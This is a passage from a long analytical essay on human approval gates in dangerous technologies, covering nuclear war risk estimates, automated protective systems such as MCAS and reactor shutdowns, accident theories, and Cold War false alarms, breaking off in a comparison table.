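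Saltini and Pan are right that a promise to keep a human in the loop does not limit the risk to any particular level. In the example, with one alarm a year, the risk would be more than 200,000 times the proposed limit with the two people and 10,000 times the limit with the machine. Nobody could confirm compliance by direct testing, because that would take about 30 million trials without a failure. The estimate would have to come from multiplying smaller probabilities, and the product is far too low if the safeguards share a cause of failure. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to measure the risk with confidence, but think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little the promises guarantee.

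### What models of inadvertent nuclear war calculate

Several researchers have tried this kind of arithmetic on real arsenals. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles because its leaders wrongly believed the other had attacked. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. For a launch to happen, a false alarm must occur, officers must take it seriously enough to alert the leader, and the leader must decide to fire.

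The model multiplies the yearly rate of each type of false alarm by the probability of each later failure, then adds the results for calm periods and crises. If the total rate is *x* a year, the chance of at least one launch in a year is 1 − e^(−x). Because the inputs are so uncertain, Barrett and colleagues gave each one a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values.

| Estimated chance per year | If leaders might launch in calm periods too | If leaders would launch only in a crisis |
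|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The false-alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983, which show just under one serious alarm a year. There is almost no data on the leader's decision, which is the last human gate. Barrett and colleagues knew of one case in which a false warning led a leader to consider immediate nuclear retaliation, Russia's alarm over a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. For calm periods, they began by treating every probability of launch as equally likely, then adjusted for this one decision not to fire, which gave an average of one in three. They had no cases from crises, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gave an average of one in two. The estimates would be far lower if one assumed that leaders would almost never fire on a warning alone, and the historical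 record cannot settle whether that assumption is right.

When Barrett and colleagues lowered the assumed rate of false alarms, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion. Fewer past alarms meant fewer examples of officers handling them safely, so the formula gave each remaining alarm a higher chance of reaching the leader. Part of the estimated risk therefore reflects a lack of data. Barrett and colleagues advise giving less weight to particular values than to ranges and trends.

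Under the model's average assumptions, the two countries spend about 14 hours a year in a crisis, but those hours account for about half the risk. A crisis weakens several safeguards at once. Leaders are more likely to believe a warning, and in the model, one kind of sensor is then enough to justify a launch, whereas calm periods require two. Even the loss of a sensor can count as a sign of attack.

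Comparisons between policies are more dependable than the totals, because each comparison uses the same guesses for both policies. If each country kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, giving both more time to check a warning, the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If both countries kept their forces at lower alert half the time, without the other being able to tell when, the median would fall to 0.5%.

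These figures cover only false actions. Barrett and colleagues say researchers need to study how either measure would affect other risks, including deliberate nuclear war, before anyone recommends it. Data on missed actions are no easier to find. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* reports that the United States regularly tests its ability to transmit and carry out launch orders but keeps the performance figures secret, and that the test methods may overstate wartime reliability.

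Because no such war occurred between 1975 and 2012, we can reject, at 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 8%. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who turned to nuclear risk, used a different method and put the chance that deterrence fails from any cause at roughly 1% a year. That is close to the median in Barrett and colleagues' main case, but both estimates draw on the same few Cold War crises, so their agreement is weak confirmation. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman acknowledges significant difficulties in applying engineering methods to nuclear deterrence. RAND, an American research organisation, has drawn simple fault trees for three routes to inadvertent nuclear conflict. It found that the United States did not appear to have a method it used consistently to assess the risk.

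### Actions whose omission is the danger

In some technologies, however, waiting for human approval is more dangerous than acting without it. When instruments in a nuclear power station detect dangerous conditions, the protection system automatically drives control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. Requiring an operator's approval might prevent a few false shutdowns, which cost money and put some strain on the plant, but it would risk delaying or missing a necessary one, which could destroy the reactor.

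On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident, but the operators cut back the flow because they saw the water level rising in one vessel and thought the system was too full. An indicator light led them to believe that the valve had closed, although it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. About half the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have been relatively minor if the emergency cooling had stayed on.

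The operators were relying on their training and on misleading instruments. Automation alone would not have fixed everything. More than two hours into the accident, a newly arrived supervisor suspected the valve, and the operators closed another one behind it. People were useful for diagnosing an unfamiliar fault over hours, but letting them override a protective action within minutes caused the harm.

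On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Each had a collision-avoidance system that coordinates with the other aircraft's to give the two crews opposite instructions. The systems told the cargo crew to descend and the Russian crew to climb. Seconds earlier, an air traffic controller who had noticed the conflict late had told the Russian crew to descend. He did not know what the systems were advising. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed its system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

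Either source of instructions could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The danger came from having two authorities when international rules did not make clear which took priority. Aviation authorities later explicitly required pilots to follow the system even when a controller contradicts it. The system only advises, so the pilots remain a gate, but Airbus has since offered an autopilot that flies the avoidance manoeuvre itself.

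Fighter aircraft have gone further because a pilot in a hard turn may lose consciousness, and a human gate then blocks every necessary action. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with a system that compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the ground. When a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots, including a trainee who blacked out in a dive over Arizona in 2016.

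The designers kept false activations rare and mild. The system waits until almost the last moment, by which time an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. The pilot can also override it. The manoeuvre is brief and, even when unnecessary, usually takes the aircraft away from danger.

MCAS, a protective system on Boeing's 737 MAX, lacked these qualities. The software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought to raise it. The two crashes killed 346 people.

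Under the cost condition, MCAS was a poor candidate for acting alone. Airline pilots rarely fly near the angles it guarded against, so true triggers were few, while one bad sensor could cause repeated false triggers. A false action could also destroy the aircraft. Boeing revised the software instead of adding an approval step. The new version compares both sensors, acts once for each event, and cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can counter with the control column. These changes make false triggers rarer and less dangerous without delaying the response when the warning is real.

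Before the crashes, Boeing had counted on pilots to recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds, though it had left MCAS out of their manuals. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) had argued that automation that leaves people responsible for abnormal conditions may expand difficulties with the operator instead of removing them. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a review of experiments which found that greater automation improved routine performance but left people worse at taking over when it failed. A person's error rate can therefore rise as the machine takes over more of the work, so the calculation cannot treat it as fixed.

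### Machines may stop, only people may start

These cases suggest a rule that a machine may stop a dangerous process by itself, but only a person may start one. The rule follows from the cost condition when stopping is easy to reverse and dangerous to delay, as with a reactor shutdown, and starting is hard to reverse and safe to postpone, as with a first nuclear strike. A human gate on stopping would then mostly cause missed actions, while a gate on starting would mostly prevent false ones. Nuclear forces already follow the rule in part, since a coded lock can keep a weapon unarmed without anyone's approval, while a launch needs a president's order.

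The rule fails when those conditions don't hold. Launching an interceptor missile counts as starting a weapon, but the people under an incoming missile cannot postpone the decision. The words "start" and "stop" can also mislead. At Three Mile Island, automatic controls started the emergency cooling pumps and the operators cut them back. Read literally, the rule would have required human approval to start the pumps, but they should count as a "stop" because their purpose was to stop the core from overheating.

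Automatic devices that each protect their own equipment can together cause a disaster. On 14 August 2003, after a series of other failures, a protective relay in Ohio registered a heavy load on a power line as a short circuit and disconnected the line. The current moved to other lines, whose relays disconnected them in turn. Much of the network went down, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

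An enemy can also exploit an automatic stop. If software could cancel a nuclear launch whenever it judged a warning to be false, an attacker would try to make a real attack look false, which is the always/never dilemma again. The veto would be far less risky if it only postponed the launch and people could overrule it.

Whether a human gate adds safety depends largely on whether stopping leaves the system in a safe state. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake. Three cores still melted because the fuel kept producing heat and the tsunami had knocked out the power for cooling. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. A nuclear-armed state can wait safely only if its forces and its means of command would survive an attack.

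## Why layered safeguards fail: two accident theories and the nuclear weapons record

Designers of dangerous technologies rarely rely on a single safeguard. They add a second lock, a second officer or a backup power supply, so that if one layer fails another should still prevent a disaster. Since the 1980s two groups of American scholars have disagreed about how much this improves safety. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued that in some technologies serious accidents will happen whatever the safeguards. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others replied that a well-run organisation can make them extremely rare. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, then tested both views on American nuclear forces.

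### Perrow's argument

Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, developed his theory after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. It has four premises:

1. Small failures happen all the time in a large system, because no design, part, procedure or operator is perfect.
2. In some systems the parts interact in complex ways, so two small failures can combine into something the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot follow while it is happening.
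3. Some of these systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next with little time or slack for anyone to step in.
4. Extra safeguards do not cure the problem, because each one adds parts and therefore more ways for failures to combine.

If all four are true, small failures will eventually combine faster than the people in charge can respond. Perrow calls the result a "normal accident" because it is built into the system, though such accidents may be very rare.

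The trouble at Three Mile Island probably began when about a cup of water leaked from a seal, according to a *Book Review* of Perrow's work written for a university course. Backup pumps started as designed, but they pumped against valves that maintenance workers had left shut two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have revealed this. The relief valve then stuck, and its indicator was misleading. Each fault was minor and had a backup, and all were in place within 13 seconds.

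On this theory, reorganising the staff does not help much either. Complex faults require people on the spot who understand the equipment and are free to act, while tight coupling requires central control because an action in one place quickly affects everything else. An organisation cannot fully have both. Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, concluded that some systems are too dangerous to exist.

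### The high-reliability reply

La Porte, Roberts and their colleagues started with organisations that seemed to disprove this, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. A carrier launches and lands jets on a crowded deck with a young and largely inexperienced crew, and half its officers leave every year. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1998) found that carriers nevertheless perform very well.

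They credited the way carriers work. At least three people control the setting of the cables that stop a landing aircraft, crews train constantly, and the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes how members of such organisations also report every mistake, study near misses and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough for problems.

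This also answers Perrow's dilemma about authority. Headquarters sets the goals and the training, and people who have absorbed both can decide for themselves in an emergency. This school accepts that individuals are not perfectly rational. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Sagan's summary of the school's view, that a properly designed organisation can "compensate for well-known human frailties".

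### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan chose a case that should have favoured the optimists. American nuclear forces had ample money, disciplined and heavily trained staff, and leaders who dreaded an accident. Since no accidental nuclear war had occurred, he searched the archives for near misses and asked what had stopped them from going further.

On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun. An officer improvised and stopped them by driving onto the runway flashing his lights. An alarm that the Air Force had installed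 for safety had created the danger.

Sagan found the same pattern at Thule, in Greenland, where the United States had a radar station to detect missiles. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, kept a B-52 flying near the station at all hours. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. On 21 January 1968 one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire in the cabin and crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the station, the radar and the aircraft would have gone silent together, and headquarters would have had good reason to think an attack had begun.

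Sagan sided with Perrow, and his conference paper *Limits of safety* gives three reasons. Redundant devices in a complex organisation often bring hidden common-cause failures. Tight coupling spreads a failure quickly. The people involved have their own interests to protect, which limits what they learn from accidents.

He later added that backups can make people careless. Someone who knows that a colleague will check the work may check it less thoroughly, and managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in 1986, a second rubber seal helped persuade officials that launching in cold weather was safe, but it failed along with the first.

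It is less clear how often backups do more harm than good. Sagan applied his argument to guards at nuclear sites, and Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a site. The simulation supported two of the three hypotheses it tested about why extra guards might make a site less secure. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that the argument shows only that planners should think carefully about how many guards to use, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

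The Pentagon's record of learning from nuclear weapons accidents is mixed. In the 1960s, the Defense Atomic Support Agency circulated *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, a classified list for commanders, and promised to add to it quarterly. But the Pentagon was slow to give up airborne alert, which kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock and led to several of the worst accidents. The flights stopped only after the crash at Thule, seven years after a bomber had broken up over North Carolina (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

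Sagan's verdict was less pessimistic than his theory. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he wrote that the military had done worse than the public knew but had still performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected".

### Which barriers failed and which held

The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* describes 32 accidents, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. Stephen Schwartz, a historian of nuclear weapons, told the American Homefront Project that government records contain thousands more, most of them less serious.

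Thirty-two accidents without a nuclear explosion are weak evidence that the safeguards were reliable. If each accident had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a one in 20 chance of none in 32 accidents. Many of the early bombs also did not have their nuclear cores inside, which weakens the evidence further. The details of each accident are therefore more informative than the total.

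On 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two bombs of about four megatons each. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 review by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the safety engineering in American nuclear weapons, on the bomb that came closer to exploding. Its power supply was meant to start only after a crew member pulled out a pin with a cord that ran to the cockpit, but the twisting aircraft pulled the pin instead. The bomb then went through its normal sequence. Pressure switches registered the fall, the parachute opened, a timer ran, the batteries came on, and when the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. Only the ready-safe switch, which the crew had left on "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion.

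Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later counted four safety mechanisms in the bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). One did not work in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more. He wrote that the remaining switch "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". In an internal Sandia film, engineers said that such switches had operated by accident in some 30 other incidents. Their failure rate is unknown because nobody has published how many were in service, but it was plainly not negligible.

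The second bomb fell without a parachute, so its high-voltage battery never came on. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the impact turned the bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts. Official accounts differ on whether its conventional explosives then went off. They did according to the 1987 review, but Sandia's *Accident Report of B52G Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base North Carolina* (1961) records no detonation of either weapon. The 1961 account is more credible because its investigators had been to the site.

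At Thule in 1968, the conventional explosives in four nuclear bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice. The barrier that prevented a nuclear explosion was part of the bombs' design. A nuclear explosion occurs only if the explosives all around the core fire at the same moment. In a "one-point safe" weapon, an explosion that starts at any single point releases nuclear energy equal to no more than about four pounds of TNT.

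On 18 September 1980, a repairman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket, which bounced and punctured a fuel tank. About eight and a half hours later the vapour exploded, killing one member of the emergency team and injuring 21 other people. The blast threw the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead stayed intact and leaked no radioactive material. Every barrier outside the warhead had failed. The case fits Perrow's picture of a trivial fault in a dangerous system, but not his emphasis on speed, because people had hours to act.

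On 29 August 2007, ground crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 for a flight to Louisiana. Nobody noticed that six still had nuclear warheads. The Air Force's investigation found that handlers had not inspected every missile in the storage building, that a control centre had not checked its records, and that an officer on the bomber had checked only the missiles under one wing, none of which had nuclear warheads. The warheads went about 36 hours without the security that nuclear weapons require, until ground staff in Louisiana recognised them.

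No one had armed the warheads, and their internal locks and safety devices worked whether or not the crew knew they were aboard. The layers of human checking failed, apparently because people at each stage trusted the stage before. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a proposal that would reconcile the two theories. The proposal is that an organisation may begin as highly reliable, then drift away from its written procedures as years without an accident make shortcuts look safe. The Pentagon's advisers found something similar at Minot, a long decline in attention to nuclear work since the Cold War.

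On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency began an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message over the telephone. The message included the word "exercise" but also, by mistake, the phrase "this is not a drill". The officer on duty believed the threat was real, chose the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" when the software asked for confirmation. Phones across the state received a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction because it had not prepared one.

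The confirmation box added almost no protection because the same person answered it, still holding the same false belief. The agency later required two people to agree. Loose coupling kept the mistake from becoming more dangerous. The public alert system had no connection to the nuclear forces, and the military's own sensors showed within minutes that there was no missile.

### Protecting a weapon that nobody has ordered to fire

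An authorisation chain controls who can give an order, but a crash or a fire can explode a bomb without one by sending enough current to its detonators. In December 1964, while two airmen were repairing the alarm system at a Minuteman missile silo in South Dakota, a small rocket charge fired and the nose of the missile, with its warhead, fell about 75 feet to the floor. The warhead stayed safe because of how engineers had built it, and the president's codes and the two-officer rule played no part.

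In the early years, crews kept the nuclear core outside the bomb until they needed it, so an accident could set off only the conventional explosives. In the late 1950s the United States introduced weapons with the core sealed inside, which were ready at once but lacked this protection, an example of the always/never dilemma. A 1959 Sandia study, quoted by the National Security Archive, concluded that safety with such weapons was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". It also warned that other countries, or the US government itself, might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a war.

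Multiple electrical locks gave less protection than one might expect, because in many older weapons the wires that armed the bomb ran through the same junction box as the wires that kept it safe. A fire that melted the insulation could let current jump from one set to the other. From the 1970s, Sandia's engineers therefore paid more attention to the order in which parts would fail.

A *strong link* is a switch that blocks the firing circuit until it receives a specific, complex signal that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. Weapons commonly have two. One needs a signal that represents a human decision, and the other needs evidence that the weapon is in flight, such as the acceleration of a missile. A *weak link* is a part that the weapon cannot explode without, such as the capacitor that stores the firing energy, designed to fail early. Engineers place strong and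 weak links close together so that they are exposed to the same heat. As a fire grows, the weak link fails and disables the weapon before the strong links can give way.

*Insensitive high explosives* are very hard to set off by fire or impact, so a crash is much less likely to scatter plutonium as the one at Thule did. But they deliver less energy for their weight, which is one reason the warheads on American submarine missiles have not used them.

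These improvements arrived slowly. A review in the late 1960s set the limit for the risk of accidental detonation at one in a million a year for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found that they could not calculate the risk for some accident conditions, and they listed four weapons for urgent attention. One was the B53 bomb, a close relative of the warhead at Damascus. The Pentagon accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, the year before the Damascus missile exploded.

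### What both theories miss

Strong and weak links are difficult for either theory to explain, because they make a weapon safer without relying on more backups or a better-run crew. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that both theories treat safety as a matter of stopping parts from failing. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 although every part did what its specification required. Its legs produced a brief, expected signal as they unfolded, and the software registered this as a landing and shut off the engines. Backups would not have helped, because no part had failed. Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive routes to safety, well below removing the hazard or simplifying the design.

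They also dispute the evidence on each side. Perrow classed nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet none has exploded by accident, while oil refineries, which he placed in a safer category, have many accidents. The high-reliability studies observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay or divert aircraft, so the system had plenty of slack. The sailor with authority over a landing could only call it off, which is nearly always safe. A bomber force on constant alert had much less freedom to put safety first.

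The objection about carriers is hard to answer, but the one about nuclear weapons is weaker. Perrow never predicted how often accidents would happen, and 32 accidents are too few to rule out a substantial risk in each. He also admitted that he might have judged some systems complex or simple partly from their accident records, in which case those records cannot be used to test his theory.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that disasters come from interactions nobody could foresee. Kroll and colleagues read Challenger, Three Mile Island and similar disasters as cases where people knew of the hazards beforehand and did not act. Much of the nuclear record fits this reading. For example, when the bomber broke up over Goldsboro, a programme to remove the cords that pulled the pins was already under way. This pattern supports Sagan's point about organisational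 interests more than Perrow's point about incomprehensible failures.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) looks for the causes of accidents earlier, in how military software is bought and designed. Near the end of the Gulf War in 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. Because the fault was well understood, the accident was not "normal" in Perrow's sense. Better discipline in the battery would not have revealed the fault.

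Ding blames a style of procurement in which contractors settle the requirements early and users try the product only near the end, when changes are expensive. His examples are the cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Patriot batteries that hit friendly aircraft in 2003, and the destroyer John McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017. He contrasts these with the 2021 Kabul airlift, where developers had repeatedly revised the software with its users. The cases show that a study that begins when the crew takes over may miss earlier causes, but four cases are too few to establish how much procurement matters compared with other causes.

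### What follows when the human gate goes

In Perrow's theory, removing a human gate makes a system more tightly coupled, because without the delay for human approval, a faulty reading can lead directly to an action. But human mistakes started the accidents at Damascus and Hawaii and recurred throughout the one at Minot, where someone checked the missiles under only one wing. A scanner that read every missile's serial number would have checked both wings. Automation could therefore make accidents rarer while leaving less chance to stop those that still occur.

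High-reliability theory points to the loss of something different, a knowledgeable person on the spot with the authority to stop. It also implies that an automated system can be safe if the people around it keep testing it and investigating its errors. Dietterich reports that the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on cruisers with the automated Aegis defence system after the Vincennes disaster. He would not use such technology where the surrounding organisation cannot work this way. Police in South Wales tried face recognition at 15 public events, and 91% of its alerts were false. Officers could cope with that many false alerts if they had time to check each one, but not if they were facing someone who might be armed.

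Whether avoiding human errors is worth the lost slack depends on how often people start dangerous sequences and how often they stop them. Accidents with dropped and burning weapons provide little evidence of how often people stop them, because no one was in a position to intervene between the fault and the explosion. The false alarms of 1979 to 1995 are better evidence, since people could keep a mistaken warning from leading to a launch.

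## False warnings of nuclear attack and what stopped them

About once every five days in 1979, American satellites and radars detected something that might have been a missile heading for North America. Each time, duty officers at four command posts, including NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon war room, conferred by telephone to decide what it was. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives the official counts for 1979 and the first half of 1980.

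| Type of conference | Who takes part | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers as well | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 | 0 |

Most of these conferences had harmless causes. The infrared satellites have to be sensitive enough not to miss a real launch, so they also react to other sources of heat. NORAD told the senators that its own computers and communications equipment produced a false warning perhaps two or three times a year, but it had kept no record of these false warnings before June 1980.

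A threat assessment conference lets commanders take early steps to protect their forces, such as getting bombers ready to take off. If NORAD reports medium or high confidence that an attack is under way, the conference immediately becomes a missile attack conference, according to a notification table published by the National Security Archive. No warning had ever led to a missile attack conference when Hart and Goldwater wrote.

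Of the four threat assessment conferences, those in November 1979 and June 1980 are among the best-known false alarms of the Cold War, while the other two are little known. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile from a submarine. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* recounts that William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, took the warning call and said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". On 15 March 1980 (the evening before in Washington's records) the Soviet Union fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) reported that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

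### B-59, October 1962

The most dangerous of the famous cases involved a submarine, not a warning system. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The US government had told the Soviet government that its ships would do this, but nobody passed the message to the submarines. B-59 carried at least one nuclear torpedo of about 15 kilotons, roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and its crew could not reach Moscow by radio. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and said, "We're going to blast them now!"

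*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the British institute Chatham House, reports that three senior officers on B-59 had to agree before the submarine could fire the torpedo. One of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to wait for orders, perhaps with help from the political officer, and the submarine surfaced. On the other three submarines in the squadron, the captain and the political officer could have authorised a launch without a third officer's agreement.

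No missile was in flight, so the officers had no deadline except their supplies of air and battery power. But nobody outside the submarine could have stopped them. If they had agreed, they would only have had to prepare and fire the torpedo. How close Savitsky came to giving the order is uncertain, because the story depends heavily on Orlov's memories, published 40 years later.

An extra person at a gate can also make action more likely. On B-130, another of the submarines, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to ready torpedoes, mainly because he feared the political officer would report him for hesitating.

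### NORAD, November 1979 and June 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a Soviet missile attack. NORAD had been testing software on its live computer system, and simulated attack data had somehow crossed into the warning displays. Engineers could not reproduce the failure, and NORAD's commander was unsure whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake as a distortion.

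Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. After six minutes the satellites had still not confirmed any launch, and officials decided there was no immediate danger, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. NORAD officers later told Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. A real attack would have left them 15 to 30 minutes. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but the Pentagon refused for lack of money. NORAD built a separate test centre after the false warning, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

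At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles instead. Twelve minutes after the first warning, a display in the Pentagon began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed, according to a declassified account held by the National Security Archive.

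A faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's messages caused the false warning. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random.

Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer then called the threat assessment conference, largely to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because its crew was following the procedure for such a conference.

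Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and sent out the false warning again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews started their engines again, but officers did not escalate the matter to a threat assessment conference.

During one of these alarms, Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at about three in the morning to say that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. He called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate and planned to advise Carter to do so. A minute before Brzezinski intended to call the president, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

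The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, while Lewis and colleagues date them to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and the faulty chip produced numbers full of twos. But Robert Gates, the later defence secretary whose memoirs are the source of the story, blamed exercise tapes. On either date, Brzezinski was inclined to retaliate until a second source of data changed his mind.

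### Serpukhov-15, September 1983

On the night of 25 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering another officer's shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's warning satellites. Shortly after midnight the system reported that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles, and its checks kept confirming the report. Petrov later explained that sunlight reflecting from the Earth towards a satellite at a particular angle could cause such an error.

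Petrov's instructions were to report an attack to his superiors at once, because the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to order retaliation. He instead told them that the alarm was false. He thought five missiles were far too few for an American first strike, and he could not find any exhaust trails. He also cited "a funny feeling in my gut". He was not certain, and had to wait another 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right.

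Petrov, often described as the man who prevented a nuclear war, had no power to start one. If he had reported an attack, the General Staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would still have had to believe the report and order a launch, and crews would have had to carry it out. Lewis and colleagues accept that someone higher up might also have concluded that the alarm was false. But Petrov certainly kept a false report from reaching leaders who would have had very little time to question it. The alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

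### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It was larger than the ones they had used before, and on Russian radar it looked much like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Five weeks earlier, Norway had written to its neighbours, including Russia, with the launch site, the expected landing zone and a range of dates, but the letter apparently never reached the radar crew.

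A single missile made little sense as an all-out attack, but Russian officers worried that it might explode high above the country to blind their radars before a larger strike. A missile from the Norwegian Sea could have reached Moscow in roughly 10 to 15 minutes. Within minutes, an aide brought President Boris Yeltsin one of the three briefcases through which Russia's leaders can authorise a launch. Yeltsin talked by telephone for several minutes with the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Kolesnikov, while they followed the rocket's path. It became clear that the rocket would land outside Russia, near Spitsbergen.

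This warning got further than any of the others, since it reached Yeltsin, the one person whose order the forces were waiting for. The only remaining barriers to a launch were his decision and the officers who would have carried it out. The radar had correctly detected a real rocket, but people misjudged what the rocket was.

### What a fixed launch rule would have done

The table compares what would have happened in each case if a machine had applied one of two simple, fixed rules to the same data. Under the first rule, the machine fires as soon as any display or instrument indicates an attack. Under the second, it reads the sensors directly instead of relying on a processed message, and fires only if two different kinds of sensor indicate an attack.

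| Case | Fire on the first indication | Fire only if two kinds of sensor agree | What would have settled it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | Fires | Might fire, since the ships and explosions were real | Passing on the American notice |
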